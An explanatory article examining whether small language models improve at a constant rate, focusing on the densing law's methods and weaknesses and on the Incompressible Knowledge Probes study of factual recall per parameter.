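# Do small language models improve at a fixed rate? Estimating the trend when release dates, spending and compute all change

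## What it means for small language models to improve at a fixed rate

A small language model is a program that reads and writes text and can run on one consumer graphics card or a phone. Small models have improved quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the smallest model to score above 60% on a common exam-style test in 2022 had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters had passed the same mark, as Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported. Several research groups have expressed this kind of progress as a rate, such as a doubling of performance per parameter every 3.5 months. People can use such a rate to predict when a given ability should fit on a laptop. How useful the prediction is depends on what the rate measures and what else changed while the models were improving.

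### Models, tests and dates

During training, a language model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters step by step to predict the text better. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of training tokens is the amount of text the model processes. More parameters generally make a model more capable, but they also take up memory, so a model's size determines what hardware can run it.

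Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0 to 100%. The exam-style test above is a benchmark called Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which covers undergraduate subjects from chemistry to law. A model's score can rise without any improvement in ability if the questions, or close copies of them, appear in its training data, which is called contamination.

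Most of the evidence on small models comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders therefore know how large these models are and can test them at will. Frontier models, the most capable ones publicly available at a given date, are often closed. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never see the parameters, and the developer may not disclose how many there are.

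The date in nearly every dataset is the release date, the day a model became publicly available. Training may have ended months earlier, so the release date only roughly indicates how old the model's methods are.

### Why "small" has no agreed limit

Published upper limits on the size of a small model differ by a factor of about a hundred. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million parameters. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, because those with 7 billion still ran mostly in the cloud at the time. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) includes models with up to 7 billion. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) and *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) both report that the field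 has no accepted size threshold.

The size limit for a small model changes as consumer hardware changes. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) therefore defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer electronic device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025 that meant most models below 10 billion parameters, but the paper doesn't set a fixed parameter count, on the grounds that any such number would soon be out of date.

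That definition suits someone choosing a model, but it makes a trend harder to measure. If the ceiling rises during the period, some of the measured improvement comes from admitting larger models. The research group Epoch AI faced this problem in an August 2025 study by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. They admitted models of up to 28 billion parameters while the best gaming card had 24 gigabytes of memory, then up to 40 billion once a 32-gigabyte card came out. A ceiling of 40 billion covers all the definitions above, but it groups together models that differ a hundredfold in size.

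Product names don't reliably identify small models. The French company Mistral AI released several models called "Small" with 22 to 24 billion parameters, but the next one, described in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), has 119 billion. It uses only about 6 billion of them to process each token, which makes it fast for its size, but all 119 billion must be held in memory, and the stated minimum hardware is a data-centre server. A trend line through the "Mistral Small" series would therefore include a model that is no longer small.

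### Four claims that sound alike

When someone says that small models improve at a fixed rate, they may mean any of these:

- Some quantity grows by the same percentage every month. The "densing law" of *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) is a claim of this type. Its quantity is capability density: the parameters a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by the parameters the model actually has.
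- Each new model in a family beats its predecessor by the same amount, however long the wait between them.
- New models come out at equal intervals, whatever their quality.
- Small models reach any given score the same number of months after frontier models did. Epoch AI makes a claim of this type, with an average lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming card.

None of these implies another. The table below shows four invented model families with three releases each. The score is an index with no upper limit, so it can keep doubling, and each family trails its own invented frontier.

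| Family | Months of release | Scores | Growth per month | Gain per release | Months between releases | Lag at each release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 12 | 10, 20, 80 | 19%, 19% | 10, 60 | 4, 8 | 10, 8, 5 |
| B | 0, 3, 12 | 10, 20, 30 | 26%, 5% | 10, 10 | 3, 9 | 6, 7, 12 |
| C | 0, 6, 12 | 10, 14, 30 | 6%, 14% | 4, 16 | 6, 6 | 9, 12, 6 |
| D | 0, 4, 12 | 10, 35, 40 | 37%, 2% | 25, 5 | 4, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |

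Family A grows by a constant percentage but is otherwise irregular. Family B gains 10 points with every release, but its releases are unevenly spaced and the lag doubles. Family C releases a model every six months, with very uneven results. An analyst who saw only the first and last scores could not tell B from C.

Family D is the most likely to mislead. Its lag is constant, but its progress almost stops after month 4 because its frontier had almost stopped eight months earlier. A constant lag means that small models improve as fast as the frontier did earlier, whatever that speed was. To infer a growth rate from a lag, an analyst needs separate evidence that the frontier grows steadily.

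Equal gains at equal intervals form a straight line, so percentage growth falls over time. Going from 10 to 20 is a 100% increase, while going from 30 to 40 is an increase of about 33%. For percentage growth to stay constant over equal intervals, each gain must be larger than the one before.

Claims of constant percentage growth are modeled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers planned their products around that trend, which helped keep it regular.

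### From gain per release to gain per year

A simple identity connects the releases to the calendar:

gain per year = gain per release × releases per year

With averages over a whole period this always holds, since the number of releases cancels out. Mistral's Small line gives a real case. Epoch AI's data include its scores on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Release date | GPQA-Diamond |
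|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2 | 17 September 2024 | 38% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 30 January 2025 | 46.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 17 March 2025 | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 20 June 2025 | 51% |

Three successors gained 13 points in 276 days. They averaged 4.3 points per release and 4.0 releases per year, or about 17 points per year. The gains varied widely (8.2, −1.2 and 6 points), and so did the intervals between releases (135, 46 and 95 days).

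The identity shows how much of a change in the yearly gain came from the gain per release and how much from the number of releases per year, but it cannot predict what a different schedule would have done. Twice as many releases would not necessarily bring twice the progress, because splitting the same work into more releases lowers the gain from each one. If Mistral had skipped version 3.1 and released the other models unchanged, the gain per release would have been 6.5 points and the number of releases per year 2.6, and the product would still be 17.

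When a quantity grows by percentages, its gains multiply. If each release is 1.5 times as good as the last and there are three releases a year, the yearly factor is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Taking logarithms turns this back into the identity above, with the logarithm of 1.5 as the gain per release.

### From a slope to a doubling time

Logarithms are also how researchers estimate exponential growth. If a quantity *q* follows

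*q*(*t*) = *q*₀ · e^(*bt*)

then the natural logarithm of *q* plotted against time is a straight line with slope *b*. The quantity has doubled when e^(*bT*) = 2, so the doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / *b* ≈ 0.693 / *b*

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the densing law's doubling time on reasoning benchmarks as about 3.5 months. That corresponds to a natural-log slope of 0.693 / 3.5 = 0.198 per month, or growth of about 22% a month and a factor of almost 11 a year. Many studies plot base-10 logarithms instead, so the doubling time is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, divided by the slope. Dividing 0.693 by a base-10 slope gives a doubling time 2.3 times too long. The conversion also makes no sense for a slope in percentage points per year, such as the 17 points above, because a score capped at 100% cannot keep doubling.

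In the AI Index's figures, the number of parameters needed to score 60% on MMLU fell from 540 billion to 3.8 billion, a factor of 142. If that took 24 months, the slope is ln 142 / 24 = 0.207 per month, and the size needed halved every 3.4 months. This is close to the densing law's rate, but it rests on only two points, and the first is doubtful because DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, had already scored 67.5% on MMLU in March 2022. Starting from 70 billion, the factor is 18 and the halving time is 5.7 months, two thirds longer.

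### What else changes with the calendar

A runner times the same route every week from January to May and gets two minutes faster. Practice may explain the improvement, but the ice on the path also melted during those months. The melting ice is a confounder, which is something that changes over the same period and affects the result, so that an observer mistakes its effect for the effect of time. Three confounders matter most for small language models.

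A change in release schedules can make steady progress look as if it is speeding up. Suppose methods improve at a constant rate, but over one year developers cut the delay between the end of training and release from six months to two. The models released in those 12 months then show 16 months of progress, so a trend fitted to release dates gets steeper.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A developer can keep a model at 8 billion parameters, raise its training text from 2 trillion to 16 trillion tokens, and use eight times the compute. The result counts as progress over time on any measure of performance per parameter. Lu and colleagues found that developers often train small models on more text than the standard scaling laws recommend for their size. Users benefit because the better model runs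 on the same phone, but the gain came from a bigger training budget, and such gains would slow if budgets stopped growing.

Investment is the hardest to separate because it works partly through the other two. Money buys compute and lets a company release models more often. It also pays for the large models used in distillation, where developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that distillation requires an existing teacher, so part of the progress in small models may depend on continued spending on large ones.

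A rate that includes the effects of changing release schedules, compute and spending can still be used to describe the past. Forecasting from it assumes that all three will keep changing as they did before.

### Why the rate matters

While only a large closed model has some dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit, its developer can monitor users, block requests and withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, as Bengio and colleagues stress, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without being monitored. If the model is also small, people can run it on their own computers. The rate at which small models improve therefore affects how much time there is to prepare, for instance by fixing the vulnerable software first.

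Suppose an ability now requires a model with 400 billion parameters, and a home computer can run a model with at most 25 billion. The required size has to halve four times before the home computer can run a model with that ability. This takes 14 months if the size halves every 3.5 months, and 28 months if it halves every 7.

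## Measuring performance per parameter: the densing law

The 3.5-month figure comes from Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who proposed the densing law in a December 2024 preprint and published an expanded version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The law concerns capability density, a model's effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the size at which a reference model would earn the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

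The reference models are all trained with the same recipe and have a density of 1 by definition. Training one at every size would cost too much, so Xiao and colleagues trained a few small ones and used two fitted curves to calculate how the others would perform.

### From a score to an effective size

One curve connects a model's size to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text: the lower the probability it assigned to the words that actually came next, the higher the loss. Xiao and colleagues measured loss on the answers to benchmark questions. They trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters on varying amounts of text and fitted

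*L* = *a* · *N*^(−*α*) + *b* · *D*^(−*β*)

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The fit supplies the constants *a*, *b*, *α* and *β*. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as it trains on more text, both with diminishing returns. With *α* = 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters removes about 19% of the first term.

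The other curve connects loss to the benchmark score *S*. It is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

*S* = *c* / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*L* − *m*))) + *d*

Here *d* is the score of a model with very high loss, often about the same as guessing, and *c* is the difference between *d* and the curve's maximum score. The curve's midpoint is at loss *m*, and *γ*, which sets the steepness, is negative because scores rise as loss falls. Models below a billion parameters score too poorly to cover the whole curve, so for this step Xiao and colleagues used larger models from MiniCPM, their group's family of small models. These had between 0.5 billion and some tens of billions of parameters and included checkpoints saved partway through training.

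To find a model's effective size, they run both curves backwards. The score gives the loss at which a reference model would earn it, and the loss gives the size of that reference model:

*L̂* = *m* − (1/*γ*) · ln(*c* / (*S* − *d*) − 1)

*N̂* = ((*L̂* − *b* · *D*₀^(−*β*)) / *a*)^(−1/*α*)

The symbol *D*₀ stands for a fixed amount of training text, one trillion tokens. It has to be fixed because a small model with a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model with little, so the loss alone doesn't determine a size. The density is then

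*ρ* = *N̂* / *N*

This example uses invented constants. Count parameters in billions, and let *a* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and the text term *b* · *D*₀^(−*β*) = 0.1. Let scores run from *d* = 25% to a ceiling of 90%, so that *c* = 65%, with *m* = 0.5 and *γ* = −10. Suppose a model with 3 billion parameters scores 77%. That score is four fifths of the way from floor to ceiling, which corresponds to a loss of 0.361. Subtracting the text term leaves 0.261. A reference model needs 8.7 billion parameters to reduce its first term to 0.261, so the density is 8.7 / 3 = 2.9.

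Finally, Xiao and colleagues take the highest density that any model had reached by each date, *ρ*max, and fit a straight line to its logarithm:

ln *ρ*max = *A* · *t* + *B*

with *t* in days. The doubling time is 0.693 / *A*.

### What the two versions found

The preprint covers 29 open-weight models released since Meta's Llama-1 of February 2023. Xiao and colleagues scored them on five benchmarks: MMLU, one of hard reasoning tasks, one of competition mathematics and two of programming. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1. By the second half of 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the group's own MiniCPM-3-4B had densities of about 3. Llama-3.1-405B was the most capable model in the set but not the densest, because of its enormous size.

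For the 2025 version, the group expanded its sample to 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The doubling time lengthened slightly. Several figures circulate for the preprint's doubling time. The abstract rounds it to three months, the slope in one version of the text gives 95 days, and later authors usually quote 3.3 months.

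| Figure | Slope *A* per day | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, abstract | 0.0076 | 3 months | 16-fold |
| Preprint, fitted slope in one version | 0.0073 | 95 days (3.1 months) | 14-fold |
| Preprint, as usually quoted | 0.0069 | 3.3 months | 12-fold |
| Journal version | 0.0065 | 3.5 months | 11-fold |

The difference between doubling every 3 months and every 3.5 months hardly matters for describing the past, but it compounds in forecasts. Over two years, the first rate gives a factor of 256 and the second a factor of 116. Anyone quoting the law should therefore say which version the number comes from.

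### One pair of models

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the law with two models. Mistral AI released Mistral-7B on 27 September 2023. On 1 February 2024, 127 days later, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched its performance with about 35% of the parameters. The size needed for that performance had fallen by a factor of 1 / 0.35, or 2.86, which gives a doubling time of

*T* = 127 × ln 2 / ln 2.86 ≈ 84 days

This comparison illustrates the idea well but gives an unreliable estimate of the rate. "Matched" is a judgement about average scores, and two models rarely tie exactly. If the true factor were 30% higher or lower than 2.86, the doubling time would be about 67 or 127 days, respectively. The dates matter just as much. If MiniCPM had been ready a month before its release and Mistral-7B had been released as soon as it was ready, the gap between the dates they were ready would be 97 days and the doubling time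 64.

The choice of pair matters even more. Gemma-2-9B, released in June 2024, and MiniCPM-3-4B, released that September, had roughly the same density, at least thirty times that of Llama-1. Measured from Llama-1, Gemma-2-9B implies a doubling time of at most 100 days, and MiniCPM-3-4B implies at most 114 days. A pair can even show a decline, as Mistral Small 3 and its successor 3.1 do on GPQA-Diamond. With enough releases to choose from, an author can find a pair to illustrate almost any rate, so the evidence for the law has to come from the fitted line.

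### Fitting only the densest models

The line is fitted only to record models, which here means models with a higher density than every earlier model in the series. Most of the 29 or 51 models therefore have no influence on the slope. Using only records is sensible because anyone choosing a model wants the best one available, and earlier good models remain available after a weak release. But the slope then describes only the best models, and the typical small model may improve at a different rate.

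*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives an idea of how much this can matter. It tracks what users pay to reach a given score on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition. For the models on the frontier, those that no other model beat on both price and performance, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A fit to all the models shows slower progress. The paper attributes this to many developers aiming at something else, such as speed or skills outside the two tests, so the slower figure needn't mean that the field was progressing slowly. The same could be true of density. A developer who wants a model to handle forty languages may accept a lower score per parameter on five English-language tests.

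Picking out the record-setting models also produces some growth by itself. Suppose 29 models came out with no progress, and their densities scattered around a fixed typical value, two thirds of them within a factor of 1.65. The highest density so far would still rise, because each release is another chance for a high value to occur by luck. After 29 releases, it would average about 2.8 times the typical value. That is small compared with the thirtyfold rise that Xiao and colleagues measured, so selection cannot have created the trend.

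More frequent releases could have steepened the trend, though. With the same scatter, going from one release a quarter to five raises the expected density of each quarter's best model by a factor of about 1.8, or 0.84 of a doubling. The journal version covers 26 months, or 7.4 doublings at the published rate. Subtracting 0.84 lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 months to about 4.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason. In the version with the 95-day doubling time, Xiao and colleagues report an *R*² of 0.912, meaning that the line accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the record density. But a record can never fall, and any series that never falls will lie fairly close to some rising line. This may be part of what Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, had in mind when they accused Xiao and colleagues of using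 "several statistical tricks to inflate the significance of their result". They made the charge in a footnote to a post about a different paper and didn't list the tricks, so it is weak evidence on its own. But anyone can check the problem with *R*² by fitting a line to the running maximum of random numbers.

### Scores near the ceiling

The conversion from score to effective size has trouble where the sigmoid is flat. There, a large change in loss produces only a small change in score. Running the curve backwards turns this around, so that a small change in score becomes a large change in loss and a larger one in parameters. The invented constants from the worked example show how bad it can get:

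| Score | Effective size (billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| 27% | 0.26 |
| 29% | 0.37 |
| 60% | 2.4 |
| 62% | 2.7 |
| 84% | 35 |
| 86% | 95 |
| 88% | 1,570 |
| 89% | none |

Two extra points raise a model's effective size by 12% in the middle of the range. Between 84% and 86%, they multiply it by 2.7, which counts as five months of progress at the published rate. At 89% the calculation has no solution, because the loss it requires is lower than the text term alone, and no reference model of any size could reach that loss on one trillion tokens.

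The real constants are different and the real curves may be gentler, but every sigmoid has this shape. This affects the trend as well as the estimates for single models, because models move up the curve as they improve. A two-point error changes the estimate only slightly for a model in the middle of the range, but a great deal for a later model near the top. Since the trend line follows the record-setting models, it is also more likely to include errors that raise a model's score than errors that lower it.

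Xiao and colleagues write that researchers will have to keep replacing benchmarks as models approach satisfactory scores on them. That is the right remedy, but each new benchmark needs its own pair of curves, and the old and new densities may not form a continuous series. A more modest precaution is to leave out any score in the top or bottom tenth of the curve's range and see whether the slope changes.

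### Small reference models from one family

Sturgeon and Chan also object that the whole scale rests on "a family of tiny in-house models". The largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters and the largest model evaluated has 405 billion, about 500 times as many, so the curve relating size to loss is an extrapolation over most of that range.

Xiao and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting the sigmoid only to models below 4 billion parameters. The fitted curve predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters well, which supports the step from loss to score. This didn't test whether the step from parameters to loss holds beyond 0.8 billion parameters, because they used the large models' measured losses instead of predicting them from size.

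An error in the level of the reference curve would not affect the slope of the density trend. If another family of reference models needed twice the parameters for every score, every density would double and the slope would stay the same. An error in the exponent *α* would change the slope, because effective size depends on the power −1/*α*. If the fitted *α* is 10% too low, the logarithm of effective size grows 11% too fast, and for record models of constant size a true doubling time of 3.9 months comes out as 3.5. Density would still be growing quickly after correcting an error of that kind.

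The two curves also come from different models. The larger MiniCPM models used to fit the sigmoid share a vocabulary with the small reference models but were trained on different data. Joining the curves assumes that a given loss means the same score for both. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared how losses on different texts relate to each other across many models, and found that the choice of training data affects the relationship more than anything else. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can predict about large ones, likewise concludes that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay fixed. These results mostly concern loss on general text. Xiao and colleagues measured loss on the benchmark answers, which is much closer to the score, so their mismatch is probably smaller. It would be larger if they added a benchmark unlike the original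 five.

The calculation would not work on every benchmark. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from the losses of smaller models and found a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. The sigmoid is more flexible than a straight line, but it still requires scores to rise steadily with size, which may not always happen. In *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), scores on a security test across twelve current models peaked at a middle size and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to larger models silently "repairing" the anomalies that give an attack away. Twelve models that differ in much besides size are weak evidence for that explanation. But wherever such a peak exists, one score can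 correspond to two sizes, so the density has no single value.

The Tsinghua group also assumes that models of different sizes have the same density if developers make them in the same way and train them fully, but the data only partly support this. Llama-3.1-405B fell short of the densest models, and Xiao and colleagues explain that developers can rarely afford to train very large models fully. If so, density depends on size in practice. Measured density would then rise if the record models became smaller, even if nobody had found a better way to train.

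### Whose scores, and whose models

Xiao and colleagues didn't test most of the models themselves. Where they could, they took scores from the developers' technical reports. Developers choose the prompts and the number of worked examples given with each question, and they have an incentive to choose ones that raise their scores. They are also best placed to know whether test questions got into the training data, but they seldom publish that information. Zhang et al. (2025), in the position paper *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, found only five models whose developers had published both their method for measuring the overlap and the resulting statistics. They obtained new information on three more by asking.

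Xiao and colleagues guard against one source of inflated scores by including only base models, which have learned to predict text but have not gone through fine-tuning, the later training that turns them into assistants. They give three reasons. First, fine-tuning data may contain human-written examples that closely resemble the test questions. Second, scores would also depend on the quality of those examples and the fine-tuning method, which have nothing to do with the base model. Third, nobody has established how the scores of fine-tuned models depend on size, so there is no reference curve for them.

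The policy works less well than it once did because developers now mix fine-tuning data into the main training run. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured its size in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates or choosing the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark results. They don't regard this as cheating, and it can happen without any test questions leaking.

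They gave the same tests to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split the models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. At equal training compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Then they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each kind of test, and the lead shrank to half a point on both. The older models gained far more from the practice, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had some.

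Two further experiments support this reading. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained only the older models on the practice material, those models beat their untuned versions by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the lead that the real newer models had shown. Newer models had shown no lead on ARC and HellaSwag in the usual format, which tests which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. When the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, the newer models had a large lead. Practice with the format can explain that lead, which would be hard to explain by memorised test questions.

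The dividing line of November 2023 comes early in the period the densing law covers, and the law's benchmarks include MMLU. On the invented curve above, going from 77% to 84% multiplies the effective size by four, so a 7-point gain from practice would look like two doublings, or seven months of progress.

This doesn't refute the densing law's trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models at equal compute, while density compares them at equal size and so also counts the gains from training on more text. A model that handles exam questions without extra practice is also arguably more useful than one that needs it. But if density is meant to measure underlying ability, the published rate is probably too high. An analyst re-estimating the trend could apply the adjustment to every model before calculating densities, since for small models it takes little compute compared with the original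 training.

The Tsinghua group also has a conflict of interest, because it makes MiniCPM. One of its models is among the densest in the preprint, and the worked example has a MiniCPM model beating a competitor. The university's announcement of the journal article also presents MiniCPM as a series with high capability density. Gemma-2-9B reached about the same density as MiniCPM-3-4B earlier in 2024, so the level that year doesn't depend on the group's own product. Whether the conflict affected the slope is still an open question. The simplest test is to refit the line without any MiniCPM models and with a reference family from another developer.

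### Checks from outside

Much of the later literature repeats the law without re-estimating it, which adds no evidence. Tan and colleagues, for example, quote its 29 models and 3.3-month figure as background to their own argument. Studies that test something close to the law have had mixed results.

The densing law has a narrower scope than its name suggests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found practically no growth in the number of facts models can recall per parameter, but Sturgeon and Chan point out that Xiao and colleagues never designed the law to cover factual recall. Sturgeon and Chan accept that models of a given size have improved on tests such as MMLU, often dramatically. They doubt the method and ask whether developers simply spent more compute on each small model.

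In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models and checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only the best models reach. They fitted this upper boundary to earlier generations of models and checked it against later ones. On four of the six benchmarks the old boundary still held, and the share of later models inside it was less than two percentage points from the expected share. In mathematics the boundary kept moving up. Like the densing law, the study tracks the best models, but it compares them by training compute, whereas Xiao and colleagues compare them by parameters. On most of the benchmarks, the best scores for a given amount of compute stayed about the same over a period when the best scores for a given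 number of parameters rose fast.

The training compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling, but estimates of the rate vary too widely to confirm or refute a 3.5-month doubling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving time of 2 to 2.9 months, depending on the averaging method. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the field and reports estimates and error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It identifies trend lines drawn through a handful of the best models as especially noisy.

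Xiao and colleagues also use prices, which offer a more direct comparison. A model with half the parameters takes roughly half the computation to run, so the cost of a given level of performance should halve at least as fast as density doubles. They report that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a halving every 2.6 months. Prices halved faster than density doubled, which they attribute to more efficient software for running the models. But they compare a newly launched product with the cheapest competitor 20 months later, and thinner profit margins can also lower prices.

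The later price data point to a slower rate. A doubling time of 3.5 months implies that smaller models would cut costs 11-fold a year even without cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* found total declines of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a breakdown of such declines in which cheaper hardware cuts costs by a factor of about 1.3 a year and better algorithms cut them by a factor of 3.2 for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond. With better algorithms alone, the cost halves about every 7 months, twice the densing law's figure. Part of the gap arises because recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises the cost of each question. The densing law doesn't capture this because it is based only on parameter counts and on tests of base models with simple prompts. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose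 replacing parameters with the computation used per answer. Parameter count is still the right measure of whether a phone can store a model, but computation per answer is better for predicting what the phone can do in a few seconds.

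## Choosing the test: skills and stored facts give different rates

The densing law's benchmarks mostly test skills such as mathematical reasoning and programming. On a test of obscure facts, models of a given size have barely improved since 2023. An analyst can therefore find a doubling every few months or no trend, depending on the test.

### Why facts take up more room

Long addition is a single procedure, and a model that has learned it can add numbers it has never seen. The founding years of towns follow no rule, so a model has to store each one separately. Better training may let a model learn a procedure with fewer parameters. A model can also solve a hard problem by writing out small steps, but this won't give it a founding year it never learned.

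Storage is also limited. Sturgeon and Chan cite estimates of 1.4 to 3.6 bits of information per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 2 gigabytes, which has to cover grammar and programming skills as well as facts. Newer models could still know more for their size, because older models may have left much of their capacity unused, but researchers have to measure whether they do.

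### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, built *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* for this kind of measurement. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, which are defined using six existing models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. None of the six can answer the questions in the seventh tier. The questions range from the capital of Norway in the first tier to the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third and the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada) in the seventh. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores.

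In the current version, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

*A* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · log₁₀ *N* + *β*₂ · *t*

where *A* is accuracy as a fraction, *N* the number of parameters in billions and *t* the release date in months. The coefficient *β*₂ is the monthly gain at constant size. Before adding the date, Li estimated *β*₁ at 0.149, so ten times the parameters bring about 15 percentage points and twice the parameters about 4.5.

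The densing law implies a value for *β*₂. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a model with *N* parameters released at time *t* should perform like an older model with *N* · 2^(*t*/3.5) parameters. Putting that larger size into the formula gives

*β*₁ · log₁₀(*N* · 2^(*t*/3.5)) = *β*₁ · log₁₀ *N* + (*β*₁ · log₁₀ 2 / 3.5) · *t*

The predicted monthly gain is the coefficient of *t*, which is 0.149 × 0.301 / 3.5 ≈ 0.0128, or about 15 points a year. Li gives 0.0129, which differs only by rounding.

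The observed gain was 0.0013 a month (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to +0.0033), a tenth of the predicted gain. If there were no trend, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 19% of the time (*p* = 0.19).

Li's published scores include nine models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which show the same thing on a small scale:

| Model | Release | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
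| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 34.4% |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 45.9% |
| Command R7B | December 2024 | 36.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 42.2% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | August 2025 | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | early 2026 | 44.1% |

At the predicted rate, the last model should have scored more than 35 points above the first. The actual difference was 6.5 points, and in 2024 Ministral 8B had already scored higher than the last model.

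This result does not rule out progress, though. The top of the confidence interval, 0.0033 a month, corresponds to a doubling of density every 14 months. The data are therefore compatible with knowledge per parameter growing at that pace, but not with it doubling every 3.5 months.

The scores also don't show that models have run out of room to store facts. Ministral 8B leads Nemotron Nano by 12 points, a gap that would normally take more than five times the parameters on Li's curve. If models of nearly the same size differ that much, most of them can't be at a hard limit. Developers may have had little reason to teach small models the founding years of obscure towns. In that case, the flat trend partly reflects developers' priorities and could change with them.

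Li's scoring treats a refusal to answer as an error, which could also hide some growth because some newer models refuse more often. But the original version, which deducted a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, gave a slightly negative estimated trend of −0.0010 a month.

### What survived the reanalysis

The original version attracted attention for its estimates of the sizes of closed models. Li fitted accuracy to size for open-weight models, then used that fit to estimate the sizes of closed models from their accuracy. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, was about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan reran the code and found two serious problems.

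According to the paper, a tier score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. This helped small models most, since they are more likely to guess when they lack the answer. Their inflated scores made the line relating size to accuracy too flat, so a high score corresponded to too large a size. In addition, at least 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, many of them because they asked about a researcher who shares a name with another. After Sturgeon and Chan corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They present this figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size.

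Li accepted the criticism and replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days. The current version of the paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and gives ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

Sturgeon and Chan found no time trend in any of the checks they ran. They refitted the model with a separate baseline for each of 22 developers, then for each of 33 model families, because a change in which companies release models could otherwise create a trend or cancel one. They also left out the models that define the tiers, left out the versions that write out their reasoning, and ran the fit with and without the floor at zero. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero. This result held up better than the size estimates, probably because it compares open-weight models whose sizes are known, while the estimates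 for closed models extend a line beyond most of the data.

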